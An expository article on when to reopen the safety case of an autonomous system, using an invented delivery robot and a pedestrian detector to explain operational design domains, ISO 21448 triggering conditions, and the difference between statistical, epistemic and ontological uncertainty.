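# When to reopen the safety case of an autonomous system: changed environments and ontological uncertainty

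## Safety cases and the assumptions they rest on

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Safety cases are common in high-hazard industries, and engineers now also write them for autonomous systems, which make decisions without direct human control. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles and built it around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

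A safety case argues that a system is safe in a given environment, so much depends on whether that environment stays the same. An industrial press stays in one hall, where the people who argued for its safety can check that nothing has changed. A driverless car operates in traffic, where roads, weather and other people's habits change without anyone telling the manufacturer, so an argument that held when the car was approved may fail a year later. Reopening a safety case means re-examining its claims, assumptions and evidence, with the power to restrict or stop the system in the meantime.

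### A delivery robot on a pavement

Suppose a company wants to run a small delivery robot through a town centre, and the robot must not hit people. The robot and its figures are invented, but the shape of the argument is the usual one:

- Claim: the robot does not hit people on the pavements of the town centre.
  - Context: a description of the robot, a map of the streets, and a top speed of 6 km/h.
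  - Assumption: nobody on these pavements moves faster than a jogger, about 11 km/h.
  - Sub-claim: the robot detects any person within five metres.
    - Evidence: test results on 20,000 labelled camera images.
  - Sub-claim: from top speed, the robot stops within one metre, which takes about a second.
    - Evidence: a report on braking trials.

A claim is a true-or-false statement that needs support from evidence or further claims. Context fixes what the claim is about. An assumption is a statement the argument relies on without proving it. Here, the argument assumes that nothing approaches the robot faster than a jogger. In the second the robot needs to stop, a jogger running towards it covers three metres and the robot covers one, a total of four metres, within the detector's five-metre range. The town council then allows electric scooters on the pavement. A scooter at 20 km/h covers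 more than five metres in that second, so the robot may still be moving when they meet. The robot has not changed and the braking report is still accurate, but the argument no longer supports its claim.

Engineers often draw such arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The British Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the symbols. Claims, called goals, are rectangles, and references to evidence, called solutions, are circles. A parallelogram holds the strategy, the reasoning that links a claim to its sub-claims. Arrows show which elements support others and where context applies. An assumption, which the standard defines as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement", is an oval marked "A". It applies to the whole argument beneath the claim it is attached to,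 so one false assumption near the top can undermine much sound work below. The standard also notes that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

### The conditions a system is built for

For vehicles, the operational design domain (ODD) covers much of the context. It is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to operate. The standard definition comes from the engineering body SAE. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (BSI, 2023), an entry in the British standards body's glossary, lists weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain road features as possible conditions. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) also includes the vehicle's own conditions, such as its speed and what its sensors can perceive, and notes that "designed" here means "specified". The robot's domain might be town-centre pavements in daylight, without ice, at 6 km/h or less.

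The operational design domain (ODD) is a written description, and the actual streets may not match it. BSI (2023) uses a separate term, target operational domain, for the real conditions a system may meet where its operator deploys it, and notes that some of these may lie outside the ODD.

A safety case therefore needs a separate argument for what happens at the boundary of the system's operating context. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) split the top-level claim into two parts. The first is that the system is sufficiently safe inside its defined operating context, and the second is that it remains sufficiently safe outside it. To support the second claim, developers have to show that the system recognises the boundary, crosses it safely, and has a strategy for minimising risk beyond it. Recognition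 matters because a rule against operating on ice does not protect a robot that cannot tell ice from wet paving.

The SACE guidance covers only work that developers do before deployment. Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024) observe in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* that much of the guidance on safety cases has likewise concentrated on design time. For a system whose surroundings keep changing, this omits the period after deployment, when the assumptions are most likely to fail.

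### Harm without a fault

Vehicle safety engineers have traditionally looked for faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug, which are covered by an older series of standards, ISO 26262. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise while everything works as built. Its central idea is that a system can have a weakness that stays harmless until some circumstance exposes it.

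The weakness may lie in the specification or in performance. ISO's example of a specification weakness is a road sign so uncommon that nobody included it, so the system cannot process it properly. Performance weaknesses include limited sensor range and limited computing power. The circumstance that exposes the weakness is the triggering condition. In another ISO example, a car's automatic emergency braking system mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The performance insufficiency is that the system sometimes misclassifies objects, and the triggering condition is whatever feature of that stretch of highway led to the mistake. Whether anyone gets hurt then depends on the rest of the scene, such as whether a truck is following close behind.

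The scooters fit this account. An inspection of the robot would have found no defects, but its specification was written for people on foot, and the first fast scooter to come around a corner is the triggering condition.

ISO notes that insufficiencies of either sort can be known or unknown at any point in a system's life. The standard calls for developers to evaluate the remaining risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Evaluating risk from unknown scenarios is an odd requirement, but probably an unavoidable one. The 2022 edition also added a clause on the period after the function is released to users. ISO is now revising the standard and had a working draft under way in July (ISO, 2026).

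### Why learned components strain the method

Engineers who write ordinary software can specify what it must do, such as brake within a set distance, and then check that it does so, but nobody can specify in pixel values what a person looks like. Developers instead collect labelled images and train a neural network on them. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, treat the chosen datasets as an implicit specification. Reviewers therefore have to examine the data as they used to examine a document. They need to ask whether the images came from places like the one where the robot will run, whether the annotators labelled them correctly, and whether the test set is independent of the training set. If the images contain no wheelchairs, the specification has a gap that reviewers won't find by reading.

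Errors also remain after training. Burton and Herd start from an ideal contract: for every input i that satisfies the assumptions A about the operating domain and the rest of the system, the output of the model M must satisfy the guarantees G. Realistic models break this contract for some inputs, so the requirement turns into a probability:

P( G(i, M(i)) is true | A(i) is true ) ≥ AC

AC is the acceptance criterion, the level of performance that developers must show before the system counts as safe enough. The failure rate weights each input by how often it occurs in the operational design domain, but for a domain like urban driving, nobody can fully describe this distribution. Developers estimate the failure rate from a finite sample, and the simple estimate treats all inputs as equally likely.

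Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose the robot's detector misses 10% of people under umbrellas and 0.1% of everyone else. If 1% of the people in the test images are under umbrellas, the measured miss rate is about 0.2%. In a wet November, when 10% of the people on the pavement are under umbrellas, the same detector misses about 1.1%, more than five times the measured rate. A test set ten times larger with the same share of umbrellas would have given the company a more precise estimate of the 0.2% rate, but would not have revealed the higher rate in November.

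Burton and Herd report that experts still disagree about whether anyone can make a convincing safety argument for complex learned functions such as camera-based obstacle detection. They also point to earlier work by Burton and colleagues, from 2021, that did make a convincing argument for a learned function. Both the function and the learning technique were simple, and the researchers could establish the relevant properties of the model and its environment with high certainty. The difficulty therefore seems to come from open environments and from models too complex to characterise, rather than from learning itself. Road vehicles tend to involve both.

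### Doubts about the system and doubts about the argument

Burton and Herd define assurance uncertainty as a lack of confidence that the safety argument is complete and valid. It differs from doubt about the system itself, such as whether a robot might hit someone. If the company might have run the robot's braking trials on last year's software, there is reason to doubt the argument even if the robot is safe. Assurance uncertainty also covers whether the top-level claim was the right one to make and whether the argument stays valid over time. In numerical terms, it is the unknown difference between the failure rate that developers estimated and the one that the public will experience.

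In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues (2011) proposed separating the safety argument, which covers hazards and how the design controls them, from the confidence argument, which gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. When the two are mixed, they wrote, the combined argument becomes large and rambling, and people overlook its weak points. They distinguish three places where doubt can enter and attach a confidence argument to each.

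- Context. The hazard list may be wrong for this town, or the assumption about joggers may be false.
- Evidence. The braking report may concern a different version of the robot. Testers may have departed from the procedure, or written test cases that miss part of the requirement.
- Inference. Both sub-claims may be true without the main claim following from them. A robot that detects people at five metres and stops within one can still swing a rear corner into somebody's leg as it turns, because neither sub-claim covers turning.

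A changed environment usually affects the context of a safety case first, but it rarely affects only the context. Once scooters are in use, the 20,000 test images no longer represent the street, so the evidence is in doubt as well as the assumption.

Hawkins and Kelly's group want each of these assertions backed by a confidence argument that would satisfy a sceptic. The argument must give grounds for believing the assertion, identify the remaining gaps in knowledge, and show that those gaps are too small to worry about. Identifying the gaps is the hardest of these demands because, although a company can list the tests it has not run, it cannot list an obstacle that nobody there has thought of. This is the problem of ontological uncertainty. Listing the known gaps is still useful because it shows reviewers where there may be undiscovered problems. For example, if nobody has analysed a program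 for infinite loops, doing so might reveal one or might give reassurance.

Some researchers have tried to express confidence in an argument as a number, using Bayesian and other methods. Burton and Herd object that such calculations need reliable confidence values for each part of the argument, and that these values are uncertain and partly subjective. Another problem is that the people who write a safety case often want the system approved. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, lists confirmation bias among the weaknesses of current practice, along with arguments constructed after the fact and safety cases that amount to paperwork. His method has engineers look for ways the system may be unsafe. This is even more necessary when deciding whether to reopen a safety case, because by then the company has a deployed product to defend.

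### Two occasions for reopening, and five responses

One reason to reopen a safety case is that developers cannot build a convincing argument, because evidence for some claim is missing or covers less than the claim asserts. The other is that a previously convincing argument loses a premise. According to Burton and Herd, this can happen when the environment changes, when someone adapts the system to a different task, or when experience in the field brings a better understanding, for instance by revealing a new triggering condition. In that last case, the two reasons are harder to separate, because the premise may have been false from the start. Developers tend to discover before release that they cannot build the argument, whereas a lost premise is discovered in operation, and only if someone is monitoring for it. Some laws now require manufacturers to do this monitoring.

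What can a company do then? It has five main responses, and each acts on a different part of the case.

When a claim in a safety case lacks support, SCSC advises first gathering evidence for it. If the search fails, the author should reduce the claim to what the evidence supports, then work upwards, revisiting every claim that depended on it. This can weaken the top-level claim too.

It can redesign the system, for example by giving the robot a sensor with a forward range of ten metres. The old test results were obtained on the previous design, so it then has to produce part of the evidence again.

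It can add a safeguard, such as a second, independent detector or a remote operator. ISO 21448 lists handing over authority as one measure. A safeguard adds new claims, for example that the operator reacts in time.

Narrowing the operating conditions to keep the robot off streets with scooters is often the quickest change, but it depends on the robot or its operator recognising those streets.

Or it can withdraw the robot. There is then no operation left for the case to defend, and the town loses its deliveries.

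The last two reduce people's exposure as soon as they take effect. Gathering evidence doesn't protect people on the pavement while it goes on, and a redesign doesn't protect them until the new robot is ready. A company that picks either of these still has to decide whether to keep the current robot running in the meantime.

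## How ontological uncertainty differs from statistical uncertainty

Gathering more of the same kind of evidence settles only some doubts about a safety case. With more test images, the delivery company would have known its robot's miss rate more exactly, but still nothing about scooters. Statistical uncertainty is uncertainty about the value of a known quantity, such as the miss rate, and engineers can express it with probabilities and confidence intervals. Ontological uncertainty is the possibility that the model leaves out something relevant, such as the scooters, without its makers knowing.

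### Two planets and an unsuspected third

In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2020), two engineers at the car-parts maker Bosch, explain the difference with a toy universe. They locate uncertainty in the models that developers build. A model here is anything that lets people draw conclusions about a physical system, such as a set of equations or a fault analysis. They borrow a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control, that regulating a system well requires a model of it. A company developing a driverless car is trying to regulate how the car behaves in traffic, so errors in the company's model can lead it to take the wrong actions.

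The toy universe contains two planets, each so uniform that an astronomer can treat it as a point. The astronomer can model them with Newton's laws, using their starting positions and velocities to calculate every later position exactly. The astronomer can also record where the planets are each night and turn the counts into a probability of finding a planet in each region of space. Both models are valid and suit different purposes.

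Aleatory uncertainty is the randomness that remains within a chosen probabilistic model. Even with perfect probabilities, an astronomer who uses the counting model cannot say where a planet will be tonight, and further counting won't help. Engineers often call this uncertainty irreducible, but Gansch and Adee add that it is irreducible only for a given model. An astronomer who switches to Newton's laws eliminates it. Similarly, a developer who treats a pedestrian's step off the kerb as random has made a modelling choice.

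Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about something the model already contains, so the astronomer knows what is missing. In the counting model, it is the gap between the observed frequencies and the true ones, and it shrinks with more nights of observation. In the Newtonian model, it appears if the planets turn out to be lumpy. Newton's laws still hold, but calculations with point masses are slightly off. The astronomer could reduce the error by using the actual distribution of mass, if it were known.

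Then the planets move in a way that contradicts both models, because a third planet is pulling on them. Neither model has a place for a third body, so the astronomer has to rebuild both. The ontological uncertainty was there throughout, but the astronomer could not have estimated its size from the earlier observations, which all supported the belief in two planets.

Similarly, in the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from its predicted path. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot in 1846. He later tried the same explanation for a drift in Mercury's orbit, but there was no extra planet. General relativity, which Einstein published in 1915, explained the drift. People can tell from a surprise that their model lacks something, but they may guess wrong about what.

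As a rule of thumb, Gansch and Adee link epistemic uncertainty to a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty to its correctness. They also suggest conditional entropy as a formal measure of surprise. This is the average information about the system that is still missing when one has the model:

H(S | M) = − Σ p(s, m) log p(s | m)

Here s runs over the states of the system and m over the states of the model. The formula makes sense as a definition, but it is a problem to use as a measurement because calculating the sum requires a list of the system's states, and ontological uncertainty means that the list may be incomplete.

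### A camera with two categories

Gansch and Adee's other example is a driverless car's camera with software trained to classify objects. Its developers expect only cars and pedestrians but believe that other things exist, so they add an "unknown" object to their safety analysis, though not to the software. In the analysis, 60% of the objects in the camera's view are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are unknown.

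The analysis takes the form of a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which tables give the probability of each outcome given its causes. This one has two variables, the actual object and the camera's output:

| Actual object | Car | Pedestrian | Car/pedestrian | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 90% | 0.5% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Pedestrian | 0.5% | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Unknown | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

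The "car/pedestrian" column holds the probability that the developers cannot assign to either answer because they don't know well enough how the software behaves, so it represents their epistemic uncertainty. The camera never outputs "car/pedestrian" itself. The shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 represent aleatory uncertainty, and the "unknown" row represents ontological uncertainty. As printed, that row adds up to 90% instead of 100%, probably by mistake.

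Suppose an object is present and the camera outputs "none". With the printed figures, the probability of this happening with each kind of object is:

- car: 0.6 × 0.045 = 0.027
- pedestrian: 0.3 × 0.045 = 0.0135
- unknown: 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07

These add up to 0.1105, so the probability that the object is unknown is 0.07 / 0.1105, or about 63%. Unknown objects make up a tenth of the objects in front of the camera but nearly two thirds of those it fails to label. If the 0.1 missing from the row belongs under "none", the probability is 66%, so the error makes little difference.

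Given this result, the "none" outputs would be a good place for developers to look for missing categories. But according to the same table, the camera labels a fifth of unknown objects as cars or pedestrians, and this search would miss those.

The 63% also depends heavily on the assumed 10%. If unknown objects were 1% of the total, and there were still twice as many cars as pedestrians, only about 14% of "none" outputs would come from unknown objects. It is hard to see how developers could measure that share in advance. The 0.7 is hard to measure too, because testing how the camera responds to unknown objects means collecting some, and whoever does so will collect the unusual objects they happen to think of.

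### What more driving can show

Collecting more data is a very effective way to reduce uncertainty about a known quantity in a stable environment. For example, if the acceptance criterion for a driverless car is an average of at least 3.85 million km between collisions, we can calculate how far test cars must drive without a collision to support the claim that the car meets it.

ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a fault, contains a formula for such cases, and Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, set out the reasoning behind it. Let A be the highest acceptable collision rate per kilometre and τ the test distance. A car exactly at the limit would have Aτ collisions on average. If collisions follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, the probability that this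 car has none is:

P(no collisions) = e^(−Aτ)

This is also the probability that a car at the limit passes the test by luck, and a worse car would pass less often. For 95% confidence, testers set it to 5% and solve for the distance:

τ = −ln(0.05) / A ≈ 3 / A

Under the statistical rule of three, the cars need to cover three times the target distance without a collision, which is 3 × 3.85 million, or 11.55 million km.

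The company fails the test if a single collision occurs. It may not keep driving to make up for the collision, because extending a failed test raises the chance that an unsafe car passes. If the company had decided beforehand to allow one collision, the same reasoning would have required about 4.74 times the target distance, or 18.3 million km. Driving 115.5 million km without a collision would support a stronger claim, an average of 38.5 million km between collisions.

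The robotaxi operator Waymo publishes measurements of this kind. Across its cities, it reports 0.28 crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle per million miles, against a human benchmark of 1.63, and it gives 95% confidence intervals for the percentage differences. In Los Angeles, the rate of crashes that deployed an airbag in the Waymo car itself is 0.00. The true rate may still be above zero. By the rule of three, N million miles without such a crash are compatible with a true rate of up to 3/N per million miles. That range narrows as the fleet drives further, if the roads stay comparable.

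Betschinske and colleagues state that the formula assumes a constant rate, independent events, and a test that covers the relevant scenarios well enough, including unknown ones. The last condition is awkward because companies drive these distances partly to learn about unknown scenarios, yet the distance counts as evidence only if they can argue, for instance from the choice of routes, that it covered those scenarios.

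### A condition that appears after the test

The following figures are invented, to illustrate what happens when the rate is not constant. The test cars complete their 11.55 million km without a collision. Afterwards a new condition appears on the roads. It affects only 0.1% of the distance driven, but within it the car has one collision per 100 km. The new condition alone adds this many collisions per kilometre:

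0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

That is one collision per 100,000 km, or 38.5 times the target rate. If the condition had existed during the test, the cars would have had about 115 collisions. The company drove far enough to detect a problem this large, but it did so before the condition existed. Another 100 million km on the old roads would have narrowed the confidence interval without bringing it any closer to the new rate.

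The old record can even delay the discovery. Say the fleet has three collisions in its first 300,000 km under the new condition, which is the expected number. An analyst who adds these to the test data gets three collisions in 11.85 million km, or one per 3.95 million km, so the car still appears to meet its target. But at the target rate, that many collisions in 300,000 km would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Companies therefore need to analyse recent data separately, and a long safe record is a poor reason to dismiss a few odd events.

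Burton and McDermid (2023) argue in *Closing the gaps*, a report on regulating automated driving, that historical data is an unreliable guide to future risk when a system and its environment keep evolving. They want companies and regulators to keep comparing observed risk with a baseline set at deployment.

Engineers can also calculate risk by adding up the ways in which harm might come about. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, propose an upper bound of this type. SOTIF is the "safety of the intended functionality" that ISO 21448 covers. For a triggering condition T, a hazardous behaviour B, a hazardous event E and a harm H:

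P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T)

Their example is a truck with sheets of ice on its roof. The sensors of the car behind may not detect the ice properly, so the car follows too closely and the ice hits it. Alternatively, the ice may start to fall and the car may make an unsuitable evasive manoeuvre. Each chain of events adds a term to the sum. Putze and colleagues state that the bound is valid on the assumption that the harm arises only through combinations that analysts have identified. A team that had never thought of ice would leave out both terms and calculate a lower risk for the same car.

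Statistics becomes useful again once somebody has named a new condition. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) presents a test of whether a performance target met under one condition is also met under another. The paper's detector finds objects with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It consists of several separately trained networks, and the system calculates an uncertainty value for each detection from their outputs. Detections with an uncertainty value above a threshold don't reach the software that plans the vehicle's movements. The target limits the average share of wrong detections among those that remain.

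Even this test relies on a list of objects that people have labelled. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* cannot rule out that, in one frame from the public driving dataset KITTI, a detection counted as wrong was of a real object that the annotators hadn't labelled.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Statistics can sometimes put a number on the unseen. I. J. Good published a method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on German naval codes. The Good-Turing estimate gives the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen:

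P(new kind) ≈ n₁ / N

N is the number of observations and n₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. The estimate works because an observation whose kind occurred only once would have been a surprise to anyone who had seen all the others. The share of such observations is n₁ / N.

Suppose the delivery company logs 10,000 encounters on the pavement and sorts them into kinds. Twelve kinds occur only once, among them a pony and a man carrying a door. From its own records, the company can estimate that 12 in 10,000 encounters, or about one in 830, will be with something missing from its list. The estimate does not show what the new things will be or whether the robot will hit them. It also depends on how people sort the log. If they file the pony under "dog", the estimate falls even though the street has not changed.

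The estimate fails when the environment changes, because the method assumes that past and future observations come from the same source. Before the council's decision, there were no scooters on the pavement for the company to miss, and the estimate of one in 830 may have been right for that street. Afterwards, scooters might make up one in 20 encounters.

The Good-Turing estimate would barely change when scooters arrive. The first scooter raises the number of kinds seen only once from 12 to 13, and the second brings it back to 12 because the company has now seen scooters twice. Good-Turing can help a company decide whether it has tested enough in a stable place, but it gives almost no warning that the place has changed.

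### Other vocabularies

Burton and Herd, in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, trace similar distinctions to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated decisions under certainty, risk and uncertainty. Under risk, the decision-maker knows the possible futures and their probabilities. Under uncertainty, in Burton and Herd's summary, the decision-maker knows only the possible futures. In their view, the job of safety assurance is to make decisions under risk possible wherever certainty is out of reach. Taken literally, even Knight's third type excludes the extra planet, since it requires a complete list of futures.

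Walker and colleagues defined uncertainty in 2003 as any departure from the unachievable ideal of completely deterministic knowledge. This covers both an imprecise measurement and a planet missing from a model. Burton and McDermid adopt the definition and divide uncertainty by how people can express it. Statistical uncertainty can be expressed as probabilities. With scenario uncertainty, people can describe plausible situations but have no statistical basis for saying how likely each one is. Ontological uncertainty is complete ignorance of something relevant, which the model therefore leaves out. The delivery company's uncertainty about scooters was ontological because nobody there had wondered whether the council might allow them. If someone had, it would have been scenario uncertainty.

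The economist Sheila Dow offers a finer scale, which Burton and Herd apply to safety arguments. Level 1 is randomness in the world, measured by variance. Level 2 is degree of belief, for which confidence intervals are an important measure. Level 3 concerns whether the evidence behind a probability is complete. At level 4, people cannot assume they know the system's structure, so reliable numbers are no longer possible. Burton and Herd add a scale of severity, from certainty through mild and severe uncertainty to ignorance. They treat ontological uncertainty as severe uncertainty or ignorance at level 4.

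Dow's scale is useful because a safety case can do well at one level and badly at another. After 11.55 million km without a collision, the test company had little uncertainty at level 2. But it was ignorant at level 4, and it could not have discovered this from any calculation at level 2. Burton and Herd therefore reserve high confidence for arguments whose uncertainty is no more than mild at all four levels.

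The vocabularies match only roughly. Applied to the robot, they might line up like this:

| Doubt | Gansch and Adee | Burton and McDermid | Knight | Dow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the next person has an umbrella, if the share is known | Aleatory | Statistical | Risk | Level 1 |
| The miss rate, estimated from 20,000 images | Epistemic | Statistical | Risk | Level 2 |
| Whether the council will allow scooters, once someone has asked | Epistemic | Scenario | Uncertainty | Level 3 |
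| Something that nobody has thought of | Ontological | Ontological | No place | Level 4 |

### Is it epistemic uncertainty by another name?

One can object that the last row of this table does not need its own name. Ontological uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that people can reduce by learning more, which is what "epistemic" means. Gansch and Adee themselves say that earlier work used only aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, and that the boundary between epistemic and ontological is blurred. Burton and McDermid describe epistemic uncertainty as inadequacy in the models used to interpret the world, which surely covers a model with one planet too few.

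The lumpy planets strengthen the objection. The point-mass model omitted the lumps just as it omitted the third planet, yet Gansch and Adee count the lumps as epistemic. The difference is that the astronomer knowingly left out the lumps. The distinction therefore depends partly on what the observer knows. For example, scooters were an unknown unknown to the delivery company on the same day they were on the council's agenda.

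I think the objection succeeds as a point about definitions, and one could treat ontological uncertainty as an extreme form of epistemic uncertainty without contradiction.

 The practical case for a separate name is stronger, and it rests on what people have to do next.

When the camera's developers write down an "unknown" object with a probability of 0.1, they turn an unknown unknown into a known unknown, but only as far as the amount of uncertainty is concerned. They can debate the 0.1, revise it and use it in calculations, but they still have no idea what the objects are. A plastic bag and a scooter fall into the same row, although the car can drive over the bag and must brake for the scooter. Nobody can collect training images of "unknown" or work out how fast it moves. The row also covers only objects, so the analysis has no place for a pedestrian's reflection in a shop window.

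Gansch and Adee defend the distinction between epistemic and ontological uncertainty by pointing to their different remedies. Developers can reduce epistemic uncertainty by observing more and refining their existing model. To reduce ontological uncertainty, they need to analyse the domain more thoroughly and extend the model.

This answer mostly holds, though the remedies overlap. The astronomer also needs observations to discover the third planet, and a company may first learn about scooters from its own driving data. The difference is in how people use the data. To improve an estimate of a miss rate, an analyst can feed new images into an existing calculation. If the analyst did the same with the scooters, filing each one as a person on foot, the miss rate would get slightly worse and the analyst wouldn't learn why. Somebody has to look at the odd cases, decide that they belong together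 and change the list of categories. In a safety case, that means revising assumptions and claims as well as updating a number.

### Four ways to cope

Gansch and Adee sort the available measures into four groups, modelled on an older scheme for dealing with faults:

- Prevention avoids uncertainty, for example through a simpler design or a narrower operational design domain. They would try this first, because it makes other measures unnecessary.
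- Removal reduces uncertainty, through safety analysis during development and through field observation once the system is in use.
- Tolerance lets the system cope with the uncertainty that remains, for example with overlapping sensors or learned components that report how unsure they are.
- Forecasting estimates how much uncertainty remains and how much will arise, so that a company can decide whether to release the product.

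A Good-Turing estimate would belong under forecasting, where companies have little help. Burton and McDermid point out that ISO 21448 offers no guidance on setting numerical criteria for how many unknown triggering conditions may remain.

Gansch and Adee doubt that tolerance helps much against ontological uncertainty, because developers can build only limited knowledge into a system. They prefer removing that uncertainty during use. Yet they write that systems in open environments need tolerance to cope with unforeseen scenarios. Both can be true of the robot. A distance sensor that makes it stop for anything solid would work for ponies and doors without needing a category for either. But if the sensor's range were still five metres, it would not solve the scooter problem, because the developers chose that range assuming that nothing moves faster than a jogger.

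Burton and Herd say ontological uncertainty cannot be managed from within the system, and they look to an outside perspective with access to other knowledge. Schleiß, Carella and Kurzidem (2022), in *Towards Continuous Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems*, are more hopeful that a system can detect this uncertainty itself. They propose monitors that let a system recognise when it has met a hazardous condition nobody knew about, since developers can hardly list every uncertainty in advance. The system then reacts at once and triggers a redesign.

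These positions conflict less than they seem to, because detecting a problem is a smaller task than resolving it. Out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike those seen in training, might stop the robot in front of something strange. People would still have to find out that the council had changed the rules and that the assumption about joggers was now false. The monitor could also miss a person standing on a scooter, who looks much like a person on foot when seen from the front.

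## A pedestrian detector and the two loops for revising its safety case

Someone has to revise a safety case when one of its assumptions turns out to be false. Simon Burton, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, developed a procedure for systems with learned components. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes how developers can gather evidence in repeated cycles until they have a convincing argument. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) adds a second cycle, which starts once the system is in use. The example in both papers is software that finds pedestrians in images from a driverless car's camera.

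### What the detector must guarantee

The requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to test. Burton wants developers to specify what counts as a pedestrian, from how far away the detector must find one, how much of the person can be hidden from view, and how many wrong answers in a row the car can tolerate before it does something dangerous. Under his acceptance criterion, the detector must correctly find each pedestrian within the critical range in any sequence of N images, with a high enough hit rate and small enough position errors to avoid collisions. Developers have to choose N and the other values for their own car. For example, a car at 60 km/h needs about four times the braking distance of one at 30 km/h, so a range that is ample at 30 km/h may be far too short at 60 km/h.

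Burton writes such requirements as a safety contract:

∀ i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

This reads "for every input i in I, if A holds, then G holds". The symbols mean:

- I is the set of all inputs the detector could receive, and i is one of them, such as a short sequence of images.
- A(i) is true if the input meets the assumptions about the operational design domain and the rest of the car, for example that it is daylight and the lens is clean.
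- M(i) is the output for that input. Burton's M covers the trained network and any software that checks or filters its results.
- G(i, M(i)) is true if the output meets the guarantees, for example that the reported position is within 20 cm of the real one.

One missed pedestrian in clear daylight would break this contract, so Burton replaces it with the probabilistic condition that the first section gave in short form. Written out in full, it is:

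[ Σ P(i) over inputs where A and G both hold ] / [ Σ P(i) over inputs where A holds ] ≥ AC

P(i) is the probability of meeting input i in the operational design domain, and the probabilities of all inputs add up to 1. The denominator is the total probability of the inputs that meet the assumptions. The numerator is the total probability of those inputs on which the detector also performs correctly. If the acceptance criterion AC is 0.9999, the detector may fail once in 10,000 inputs, weighted by how likely each input is.

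### Where the argument leaks

Nobody knows P(i) for city traffic, so developers cannot calculate this fraction. Instead, they count failures in a test set:

λ = (test inputs where A holds and G fails) / (test inputs where A holds)

The safety case then relies on 1 − λ ≥ AC in place of the real condition. The count weights all test inputs equally, so Burton advises developers to choose inputs that reflect the distribution they expect. This works only if their expectations are right. The delivery robot's miss rate rose fivefold in November because its developers had expected fewer umbrellas.

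Inputs that violate the assumptions A drop out of both the numerator and the denominator of the failure rate, so they don't affect it. Suppose a fleet of cars encounters 100,000 people in a month, and the safety case assumes that all of them are on foot. For 98,000 people this is true, and the detector misses 98 of them, or 0.1%. The other 2,000 are riding scooters, and the detector misses 200. The failure rate under the contract is still 0.1%, but the detector has missed 298 of the 100,000 people, or about 0.3%, which is three times the rate in the safety case. Burton and Herd suggest that developers also test the detector on inputs that violate the assumptions, which can show whether the assumptions were reasonable, but developers can only test violations they have thought of.

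Testers often can't check G directly either, because whether an output would have prevented a collision depends on the rest of the car and on the traffic. They instead measure properties such as recall, the share of actual pedestrians that the detector finds, on the hypothesis that these properties correlate with safe behaviour. If the hypothesis is wrong, a detector can pass every test and still be dangerous.

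Burton and Herd think that the gap between estimated and actual failure rates depends especially on whether the evidence is complete and whether people understand the environment's structure, which are levels 3 and 4 on Dow's scale. In a 2023 talk on *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton described a "specification paradox". Developers use machine learning because they can't specify the behaviour they want, but they have to specify the conditions under which the system is safe to make a safety argument. Taking the test data from the same source as the training data doesn't solve this, because both sets will tend to lack the same things.

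### Four categories of evidence

Burton sorts the evidence for a learned function into four categories. He doesn't expect any one of them to be enough.

The most direct evidence is a measurement of the failure rate, λ. A lower target requires a more precise estimate. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million takes three million independent inputs without a failure. Thirty successive images of one pedestrian are far from independent, so they can't be counted as thirty inputs.

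Developers also need to analyse the detector's weaknesses, starting with how its errors are distributed. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 10% of images, and the car needs to detect each person at least once in five images. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing someone five times in a row is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Now suppose instead that 1% of pedestrians wear something that makes the detector miss them every time, while it misses the others in about 9% of images. The overall miss rate is still about 10%, but the car fails to detect about one person in 100. Filtering software can compensate for scattered misses, but not for consecutive misses of the same person.

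The same category covers tests of whether the detector handles all relevant types of input and whether small disturbances, such as sensor noise, change its output. Developers can also check whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of detections with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Missed pedestrians are often more dangerous than false alarms and harder to catch afterwards, so Burton would sometimes accept more false alarms to reduce misses.

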